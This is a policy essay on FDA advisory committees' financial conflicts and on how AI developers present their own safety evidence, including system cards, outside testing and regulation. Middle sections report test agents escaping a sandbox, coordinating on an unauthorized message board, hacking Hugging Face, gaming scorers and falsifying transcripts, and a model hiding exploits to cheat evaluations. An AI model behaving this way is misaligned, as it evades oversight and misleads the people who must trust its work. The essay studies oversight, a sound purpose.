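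Abola and Prasad examined 49 meetings of the cancer committee. The 103 speakers they studied appeared at 28 of those meetings, according to the systematic review *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry*. Only six of the 103 expressed negative opinions, generally asking for better data on safety and effectiveness, and none of the six reported a financial tie (*Surprising Conflicts of Advisory Committee Speakers*, 2016). Searching online, Abola and Prasad also found two speakers who had not mentioned that the drug's maker had funded their organisations. Vinay Prasad, later a senior FDA official, said that "the industry has hijacked that microphone" and was using it for a second presentation, Pharmacy Times reported.

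McCoy and colleagues estimated that speakers at the painkiller meetings who disclosed a tie were six times more likely to support approval, according to *Conflict of Interest Among Public Speakers at FDA Advisory Committees*, from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The estimate must refer to odds, because about 62 per cent of speakers without a known earlier tie also supported approval, and six times that would exceed 100 per cent. A review of such studies by Gentilini and colleagues found odds ratios between 3.0 and 6.1. Rand's figures imply an odds ratio of only about 2, though this is a rough conversion from a single published number.

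#### Disclosure is voluntary

The FDA encourages public speakers to disclose their financial ties but does not require it. In 2005 Public Citizen's *Letter Supporting the Strengthening of the Open Public Hearing* reported that 72 per cent of speakers made a statement about their finances when the chair asked for one at the start, compared with 58 per cent when the chair did not. Public Citizen wanted disclosure to be compulsory and committee members to be able to question speakers about their ties. The FDA rejected the call for such questions, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Policy On Financial Conflicts Of Public Speakers At Advisory Panels Unchanged*.

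A company can also use the public hearing to avoid scrutiny of its evidence. In November 2003 a generic drug maker declined to join the formal part of a meeting on anaesthetics, then sent someone to speak at the public hearing. Dan Roden, a voting consultant, objected that the committee had no chance to review the company's presentation and data beforehand.

It is unclear how much public testimony affects members. Device panel members in the 2017 survey rated public comments well below documents and presentations, though people may underestimate how much a moving story affects them. Rand said in the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings* (2025) that her team could not link testimony to committee recommendations, because committees consider much other evidence. Her team is interviewing members about how they interpret what patients tell them.

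The best-known suspected case is the June 2015 meeting on Addyi, a drug for low sexual desire in women. The committee backed the drug, and critics worried that industry-funded advocacy had swayed the vote. Stanford Law School notes that the FDA's disclosure recommendations seem to have been followed at that meeting. Telling members about a financial tie may not be enough if the testimony itself persuades them.

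### Why hear patients whose travel the sponsor paid for?

In Rand's study, 44 per cent of the patients and family members disclosed a tie, and for most of them it was paid travel. Rand told the Harvard Gazette that most patients can't afford to come to the FDA's headquarters in suburban Maryland on a working day. A plane ticket is a much weaker reason to praise a drug than a consulting contract. Counting both as ties, as these studies do, makes the patients look more compromised than they probably are.

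Patients can tell the committee things that a trial may not measure, such as which symptoms matter most and what side effects they would accept. The three members who backed camizestrant thought that postponing chemotherapy was valuable, and people who have had chemotherapy know better than most how valuable that is. Patients are much less reliable judges of whether a drug works, because someone who improved during a trial cannot know whether they would have improved anyway.

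The larger problem is how the sponsor chooses speakers. Suppose 500 people take a drug in a trial, 50 do remarkably well and 50 drop out because of side effects. If the sponsor flies in eight of the people who did well, the committee hears eight favourable accounts. All are sincere and accurate, and the speakers would have said the same if the sponsor hadn't paid for their travel. Public Citizen complained that "there is rarely anyone to fly out the patients with negative experiences".

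The FDA could pay for patients' travel itself and invite trial participants at random, including some who dropped out. That would be better than refusing to hear patients whose travel the sponsor paid for, which would leave the hearing to people who live nearby or can afford the trip and would still miss the patients who did badly. Remote testimony would also reduce the need for travel. The Milken Institute (2024), a think tank, proposes collecting patients' experiences through structured, scientifically validated questions, which could reach far more people than an hour of speeches.

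These ideas might satisfy both sides of the argument over the open public hearing. According to Citeline's *US FDA Advisory Committee Open Public Hearing Changes Urged*, patient groups want committees to pay more attention to patients' experience, while consumer groups and academics want them to hear from people harmed by the drug.

### Patient and consumer representatives

Unlike public speakers, patient representatives usually have a vote, and some consumer representatives do too. They seldom have direct ties to companies, but many help run organisations that take company money.

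Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 voting meetings of 12 drug committees between 2013 and 2022. (Genevieve Kanter is the Pham-Kanter who carried out the 2014 study of members' votes.) They counted a tie when two things were true in the calendar year of the meeting:

- The representative was a leader of an advocacy group, support group, patient information group or medical research foundation, or was repeatedly active in it. Unpaid roles counted, but involvement of less than three months did not, and neither did donating to the group.
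- A pharmaceutical company gave money to that organisation.

| Representative at the meeting | Organisation funded by any drug company | Organisation funded by the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 25.8% of meetings | About 7% |
| Consumer | 17.4% | About 5% |
| Either | 38.0% | 10.7% |

The sponsor had funded a representative's organisation at about 25 of the 234 meetings. Kanter and Mankowitz assumed that an organisation received no company money if they could not identify its donors, so the true number may be higher.

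The rates varied widely between committees. Consumer representatives had ties to company-funded organisations at 88.9 per cent of the nervous system committee's meetings, but only 39 consumer representatives served across all the committees, so one person's tie could count at many meetings. The study also counts a group that received one small donation the same as one that depends on company grants. In earlier research that Kanter and Mankowitz cite, 12 per cent of patient organisations got more than half their funding from industry.

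Representatives' links to sponsor-funded organisations often went unmentioned at the meeting, so the public often could not have known about them. Even when a representative names an organisation, nobody has to name its donors. The FDA may know more. Its 2016 draft guidance treated active participation in an organisation with financial links to the sponsor as an appearance problem, so any authorization to take part in the meeting would be confidential. But representatives may also fail to report such links to the agency. The relevant section of the disclosure form, "Other Involvements", takes up about 2 per cent of the form and does not explicitly mention ties through organisations.

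Kanter and Mankowitz did not compare the votes of representatives with and without such ties. Joseph Golec, who has studied members' votes with Cooper, said that patient representatives recommended approval more often than other members, but there were too few of them to draw firm conclusions about the effect of ties (*Surprising Conflicts of Advisory Committee Speakers*). Patients may want more treatments to choose from even if they have no ties. Still, a single representative could decide a close vote. The Milken Institute wants every committee to have a patient and a patient advocate as permanent voting members, which would make it more important to know who funds their organisations.

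### The sponsor's outside experts

The professors who speak for a sponsor are often leading specialists in the disease. When Lurie and colleagues published their study in 2006, company employees, company consultants and the FDA's own guest speakers did not have to declare their ties at the meeting. In February 2023 the FDA proposed asking guest speakers to disclose their interests voluntarily, according to BioWorld's *US FDA looks to expand transparency to adcom guest speakers* (2023). GAO's 2026 audit describes disclosure as a requirement for guest speakers. There seems to have been no similar change for sponsors' consultants.

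Researchers at Oregon Health & Science University checked payment records for 38 American doctors who had spoken for companies at 35 FDA cancer committee meetings between 2011 and 2015. *Researchers Find Most Expert Speakers at FDA ODAC Meetings Receive Sizable Industry Payments* (Brennan, 2017) reports that 35 of the doctors had received money from industry, with a median of $35,435. The researchers could trace payments from the sponsor itself to only 18, but the records covered a limited period, and companies with no product on the US market did not have to report payments.

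Experts who were cited more often also received more money. Companies may seek out the most influential doctors, or working with companies may help doctors publish more. The study could not distinguish between these explanations, and it did not examine votes.

The financial ties of experts who present for the company are probably less misleading than those of public speakers. Committee members can see that these experts are on the company's side, even if they don't know how much they were paid, but a patient with financial ties who speaks at the public hearing may look independent.

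### Industry representatives

Industry representatives have the most obvious financial ties, since most work for a company. According to an FDA training text, a group of firms nominates them, and they join the discussion but cannot attend closed sessions.

In April 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced that the agency would limit committee membership for employees of the companies it regulates "where statutorily allowed". The FDA made exceptions for representatives required by law and, in rare cases, for people whose expertise it could not find elsewhere. Company employees could still attend and present. Makary said he wanted to replace industry representatives with patients and family caregivers wherever possible.

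A 1997 law limits the FDA's ability to exclude industry from its expert panels. It requires panels to include a representative of drug manufacturers that the matter does not directly affect, as MedTech Dive explains. In BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'*, Kanter says the law may apply only to committees created since 1997, or only to panels that discuss clinical trials and drug approvals. On the second reading, the FDA would have to keep industry representatives at the meetings where sponsors have most at stake.

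Kanter expected the policy to have little effect because industry representatives don't vote, and she thought the scientific members' ties mattered more. She and the consultant Steven Grossman also saw some value in the representatives, who can point out, for example, that manufacturing or supply problems would make a recommendation hard to carry out. The sponsor generally cannot raise such points unless a member asks. If the FDA replaced the industry representatives with patients, it might exchange an open financial tie for a hidden one, since a patient's organisation may also take company money.

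### Payments after the meeting

A company can also pay members after they vote. According to Gizmodo, the journal *Science* in 2018 investigated doctors who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs between 2008 and 2014, all of which won approval. *Science*'s reporters searched for payments from 2013 to 2016 in Open Payments, a public database of what companies give doctors and teaching hospitals.

BioSpace reported that 40 of 107 doctors on advisory panels had received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of drugs their panels had backed or from competing firms. Of the 40, 26 had received more than $100,000, and seven at least $1 million. No member declared a tie at the meeting on AstraZeneca's anti-clotting drug Brilinta, but four later received money from the company for travel and advice.

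The FDA replied that members must disclose a prospective employer but not payments they anticipate. Requiring them to disclose future payments would be hard, since a member may not know who will hire them two years later. But some payments came during the doctors' service or in the year before it, and *Science* found them in the doctors' own publications, not in the FDA's disclosures.

The investigation doesn't show that companies rewarded favourable votes. It covered only drugs that won approval, and its totals include money from competitors and research grants to the doctors' institutions. Companies would also want to work with leading specialists regardless of how they had voted. A better test would check whether a drug's maker later paid more to members who voted for it than to those who voted against it. Researchers could try this with public records, since the FDA's transcripts name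 each voter and Open Payments names the companies.

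## Where do AI developers already present their own evidence to overseers?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems test their own models and write up the results, much as drug sponsors do. They show this evidence to their managers, the public, outside testers and regulators. Unlike the FDA when it reviews a drug, few of these readers have both the underlying data and the power to keep the product off the market until they are satisfied.

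| Setting | Who writes | Who reads | Records the reader gets | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | The developer's staff | Senior managers | Potentially everything the company holds | Stop a training run or release |
| System cards and risk reports | The developer | Anyone | Results and explanations | Criticize, or use another product |
| Outside testing | The tester, often with edits by the developer | The developer, then the public | Access to the model, sometimes internal records | Refuse to sign the text |
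| EU AI Act | The developer | The European Commission's AI Office | Documents, and access to the model on request | Fine the developer or restrict the model |
| California's frontier AI law | The developer | The public and state officials | Published reports, risk summaries and incident reports | Seek civil penalties |
| FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee | Mainly the FDA | Outside experts | Background papers on a type of product | Advise the FDA |

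### Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5

In a system card, a developer reports its tests of a model and its judgement of the risks. Anthropic published the card for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day it announced the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) opens with a summary of the company's own conclusions.

Anthropic judges that Opus 5.5 could help someone make known chemical or biological weapons but not new ones. It bases the second judgment on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which had weaknesses that Anthropic thought ruled out help with new weapons. Opus 5.5 performed only slightly differently and still had several of those weaknesses. Anthropic also concludes that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing its researchers, and that AI has not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's development work. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm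 from misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, as low.

The summary includes unflattering results. Opus 5.5 was tested as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools, without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production. It refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work, so the two results may have the same cause.

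The opening paragraphs of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) highlight a different safety result, the model's record score on an automated audit of its behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios. Both results are accurate, and Anthropic acknowledges that its alignment tests have limits. But a customer who reads only the first few paragraphs will learn only about the better result. Outsiders can't easily check either one, because the company designed and ran the tests.

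The misalignment rating comes from a separate document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings is built around eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that known misalignment would probably do little harm. Anthropic then lists reasons it could be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than it believes. Readers can therefore see which step of the argument to challenge, which is harder with a list of scores. The report also covers some unreleased models, which a system card for a new product might not mention.

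### Outside testers

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested Opus 5.5 before its release. According to METR (2026), it had remote access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, one of them a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR took no payment. It wrote the first draft of its findings, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version in the card.

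Anthropic writes in the card that external testing was consistent with its conclusion about AI research. This is limited support, because METR did not set out to check whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR also did not assess the model's alignment, so its work provides no support for the low rating on misalignment.

Readers can easily mistake this kind of testing for approval. Key4biz titled its article on Opus 5.5 *Anthropic rilascia il primo modello approvato da soggetti esterni* ("Anthropic releases the first model approved by outside parties"), but the article says the tests were neither a certification nor an authorization to release the model.

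Developers had discussed outside oversight for years. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, found that all three intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards. In September 2026 Anthropic went further and committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to match it. Evaluators inside a company could examine its training records and monitoring as well as the finished model. The voluntary White House accord also provides for outside auditors. The value of either arrangement will depend on which records the evaluators and auditors can see and whether the company can edit their findings.

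### Regulators in Europe and California

Regulators can demand evidence that developers would rather not share. In the European Union, the AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to things like public health or security. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to the model and its source code. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need the office's approval to release a model.

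California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. They must also give the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. They must report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

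OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply with both laws. Under the EU rules, OpenAI writes a safety and security report on each covered model. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says OpenAI has committed to considering at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. OpenAI must revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration increases the risk.

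The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released, but only in some cases to models it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might evade oversight. This may leave a gap, because companies test and use powerful models long before release, and never release some of them.

### The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee deals directly with AI products. It first met in November 2024 to discuss how the agency should regulate medical devices that use generative AI, from development to monitoring after sale. Its second meeting, in November 2025, was about generative AI devices for mental health, such as chatbots that offer therapy. The FDA had not yet authorized any such devices.

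At both meetings, the FDA wrote the background paper and the questions, and members discussed what evidence the agency should ask for. For instance, it is less clear what a trial has tested when the product is a chatbot rather than a drug, because a chatbot may give the same patient different answers and its developer may update it after the trial ends. No company's application was under review, so members had no sponsor's trial to examine and no product to accept or reject. The meetings therefore offer little evidence of how a committee would handle an AI developer's case for its own product, though the members' advice could shape what developers have to include in such a case.

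### Two accounts of the Hugging Face incident

An accident in July 2026 provided the best chance so far to compare a developer's account with an outside one. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when AI agents broke out of the isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

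On 26 August, OpenAI published a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a technical report on the incident. The same day, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their investigation ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's technical report to 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

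| | OpenAI | Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to July, with plans for the future | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the data from 7 July on |
| Subject | Events, causes, missed warnings, security and planned changes | Seven questions, mostly about the agents' instructions, actions, reasoning and cooperation |
| Records | Its own systems and staff | About 1,300 agent transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries and talks with nine OpenAI researchers |
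| Control over the text | OpenAI | The three authors, but OpenAI could remove non-public information |

#### What the outsiders could see

The outsiders worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They had planned a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data. For the earlier visits, the company had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. It later ran a simple search for agents that had used an unauthorized message board and shared the resulting 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the earlier set. To check whether this was enough, the outsiders picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They estimated that they had slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

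That is a better check than a reader of a system card could make, but it depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The outsiders could not search the company's systems or run the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits to analyse the records. There were too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They warned that it had made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and might have misled them without their noticing.

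OpenAI also had some influence over the text. The outside investigators' private report to the company included over 100 excerpts from the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback. They acknowledged that a worry that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions, and wrote that OpenAI had not removed anything else they considered important.

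#### Where the accounts differ

The two accounts agree on the main facts. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they looked for ways to cheat instead of stopping. They found a way to communicate with one another, although they were supposed to work separately, and many joined an attack that some recognized was outside their task. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

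OpenAI and the outsiders differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. The outsiders concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many of them already knew their tasks were impossible. This is partly a difference in emphasis, since OpenAI also found that many agents kept going because of mistaken ideas about the scorer. But if the outsiders are right, hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that were trying to deceive the scorer.

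The accounts also give different impressions of how many agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes several that declined, including one that reasoned "clearly unethical. We won't", and concludes that some ethical limits could remain in place. Wijk and colleagues report that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in. OpenAI's examples are real and it doesn't claim they were typical, but without that figure a reader could easily overestimate how common refusal was.

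The outsiders paid much more attention to attempts to falsify records. At least 20 per cent of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent succeeded in faking part of one. The fakes they found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning suggests they wanted to fool the scorer, not people. OpenAI's blog post lists four patterns of misalignment behind the incident: cheating to earn a better score, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorized communication and adopting other agents' goals. It doesn't include falsifying records, although that affects how far later investigators can trust the transcripts.

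#### What only OpenAI could report

Some of the most damaging facts came from OpenAI. In late May, a team there noticed agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation whose agents were communicating through a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The system failed in early July, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The break-in at Hugging Face began four days later, and OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

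The decision of 27 June appears in OpenAI's technical report but not in the blog post's 16-entry timeline. But the blog post concedes that early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", which is blunter than the technical report's "could have". Journalists easily found the missed warnings, and Axios put them in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The outsiders could not have covered the warnings properly because OpenAI's response and the earlier training incidents were outside the agreed scope.

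That scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The company says its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. It also says its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but doesn't make clear whether they checked these figures.

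The claim about monitoring needs particular caution. For its review of past training, OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the current system includes those improvements, its success on the same incident is weak evidence of how well it would catch something new.

#### A fuller investigation

METR had already described what a complete investigation would involve. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that such an investigation would also examine whether the behaviour came from particular training runs and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. The agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions.

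Some readers blamed the company for the limits. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one called for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, has by law. The criticism of the terms is fair, though OpenAI had no obligation to let the outsiders in and gave them more data each time they asked. The case for a legal right of access doesn't depend on whether OpenAI behaved well, because a company that expected a worse report could have refused to invite anyone.

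### Safety cases before training

The incident happened during a test of an unreleased model, so a document published at release would have come too late to prevent it. On 28 September OpenAI proposed requiring companies to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the documentation should ideally amount to a safety case.

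*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. An AI developer might claim, for example, that agents can't do serious harm during a test. It would then have to show that they can't leave the test environment, that monitors would notice if they did, and that staff would stop them in time. OpenAI could have made a case like this before the July incident, but it would have failed on all three points. The test environment had unknown flaws, the monitors for the models' reasoning weren't running on that evaluation, and staff had already let a suspicious run continue. An experienced reviewer could have found the second problem by asking which monitors were switched on.

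Under the proposal, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists these reviewers as a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody responded to a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

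Giving several people a veto is a stronger safeguard than requiring one signature, and these reviewers could see any records they asked for. But they all work for the company that wants to train the model, and some may also be responsible for research that depends on it. OpenAI described the safety case as an aspirational "north star" and doubted that AI developers could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new generation of models behaves in ways that are hard to predict.

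OpenAI's guidelines also recommend storing agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This would help later investigators and address one of the outsiders' main doubts about the Hugging Face records, provided that the storage captures what an agent actually did. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply when a company uses or sells a finished model.

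### Proof at each new threshold

OpenAI extended the idea to the whole industry on 30 November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Before crossing a limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. At the first limit, the main test would be whether it can reliably monitor what its models are doing. Altman and Brockman argued that common standards would let careful companies slow down without losing ground to rivals, and cited their own pause in training in September.

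OpenAI's new proposal left open who would enforce its limits and what role governments would have. The omission is notable because OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules in September (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open*). Hours before the proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put forward ideas for legislation on the pace of AI development, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

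To decide when a model reaches a limit, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of pieces in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives each correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

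Perplexity is hard to use as a common standard. A model's score depends on the text and on how the model divides it into pieces, so two companies' figures may not be comparable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that comparing laboratories is difficult and that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could make a model much more capable without getting closer to the limit, so the other tests would matter.

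OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time to encourage a shared measure of progress. But it calculated the figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

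## Which lessons carry over to an AI developer?

An AI developer can frame its results much as a drug sponsor can, because it also decides what to measure and how to count. The FDA's safeguards against framing carry over only in part. The medical evidence most strongly supports two of them, a separate review of the same evidence and access to the records behind it. In the United States, outsiders usually need the AI developer's agreement to do the review or see the records.

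### One model, three estimates

METR's best-known measure of an AI model is its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long people take to do the task. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the time horizon is not how long the model can keep running.

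In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models later involved in the Hugging Face break-in. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to uncover the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR chose to score these attempts.

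| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solving it honestly twice, cheating five times and failing three times. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 40 per cent (two out of five) if the cheating attempts are excluded. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50 per cent, so this task could be shorter or longer than the model's time horizon depending on how cheating is counted.

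Excluding attempts also left no data for several of METR's most informative long tasks, so the 71-hour estimate is compatible with anything from under two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

A reader who saw only the 11.3-hour estimate would have thought GPT-5.6 Sol roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker than Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Someone who saw only the highest estimate would have thought the model could do nearly seven weeks of a person's work. The 71-hour estimate would have looked like a sensible middle figure, and readers would not have known how little data supported it.

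None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may sometimes be wrong. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating assumes they would otherwise have gone like the rest, but a model may cheat mostly when it is stuck, as many agents did in the Hugging Face incident. Counting cheating as success credits the model with solving a problem it avoided, although the cheating did show some skill, which an overseer worried about hacking would want to know about.

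Drug trials have a similar problem with patients who drop out, and statisticians normally decide in advance how to count them. METR also had a standard rule, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. A fixed rule stops a tester from picking the most favorable result afterwards, but the result can still be unreliable. METR published all three estimates and wrote that it considered none of them a robust measurement.

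An AI developer's bias is also harder to predict. A drug sponsor wants its product to look effective and safe to every audience. An AI developer might prefer the high figure for customers and the low one when a regulator asks whether the model is dangerous. Publishing all three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol made it difficult for anyone to pick figures this way.

Without a usable measurement, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. From these it judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones and could not fully automate AI research. The judgement may well be right, but it depended partly on the developer's own figures.

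### Six safeguards and their AI counterparts

#### A separate reply to the same evidence

Medical regulation provides fairly good evidence for having the regulator reply separately to the sponsor, though it comes from cases and surveys, and nobody has compared committee votes with and without an FDA reply. Members of the Aduhelm committee quoted the FDA's statistical review when they voted against the drug, and device panel members said they gave the agency's written material more weight than the sponsor's.

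METR's evaluations are the closest routine counterpart in AI to FDA review. But METR mostly runs its own tests, whereas FDA reviewers re-examine the trial the sponsor relies on. A developer's claims may therefore go unchecked even when outsiders have tested the model. Outside review came closer to the FDA's only after a serious accident, the Hugging Face incident, when Wijk and colleagues investigated the same events as OpenAI and drew attention to things the company had played down.

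No one in AI yet has the job of responding to a developer's document, claim by claim, before the model's release. The FDA's point/counterpoint format would suit system cards. An outside reviewer could write a response under each claim, and the developer could correct its own text but not the reviewer's.

A bill in Congress would move in this direction. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would require independent audits of the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An audit could amount to a reply to the company's evidence, or it could only check that the company had followed its own procedures.

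#### Access to the underlying records

The evidence for this safeguard is the strongest of the six. An FDA reviewer found problems in the files of the main rosiglitazone heart trial that no summary would have shown, and GSK later admitted that it had kept safety data from the agency. Other FDA reviewers took a more favourable view of the trial, so access to the files did not settle the dispute, but it gave reviewers much more evidence to debate.

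For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, apparently without some of the usual safeguards. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire on risk and told METR about incidents inside the company. This is far more than readers of a system card get. But METR wrote that a test before release cannot show whether future models have merely learned to evade monitoring, because finding that out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

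AI overseers could check a doubtful result more easily than the FDA can, because a tester can give the same model the same task hundreds of times, while repeating a five-year heart trial is impractical. This works only if the developer keeps that version of the model and lets the tester use it. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not run the main model involved.

American overseers have no general right to these records. On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would change this for the government. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models and information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks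 or chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

#### The overseer writes the question

Some evidence suggests that the wording of a question matters. Cancer committee members found some questions much harder to vote on than others that seemed almost the same. But the Aduhelm questions favoured the sponsor, and the committee still voted against the drug. Nobody has randomized the wording to see whether votes change.

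AI developers mostly write the questions they are judged on. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines the levels of ability the company considers dangerous, and METR, in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, gave an opinion on whether the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. An outsider can answer such a question honestly without asking whether the company set the level correctly. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is wary of new AI rules but raises the same problem, asking who sets the criteria and who decides that a model is safe enough.

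Congress could write the question into law, though companies may help with the drafting. Anthropic has pitched its own bill to lawmakers, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

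In drug law, the sponsor has to show that its product is safe and effective. Anthropic's draft would reverse that burden of proof, so the government would have to show that a model is dangerous. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

#### Deadlines and reading time

The FDA has detailed deadlines, but no study has measured whether members decide better when they get documents earlier. The nearest evidence is Canen and Iaryczower's simulation, in which less time for hearing presenters led to worse recommendations. Of the six safeguards, this one has the weakest support.

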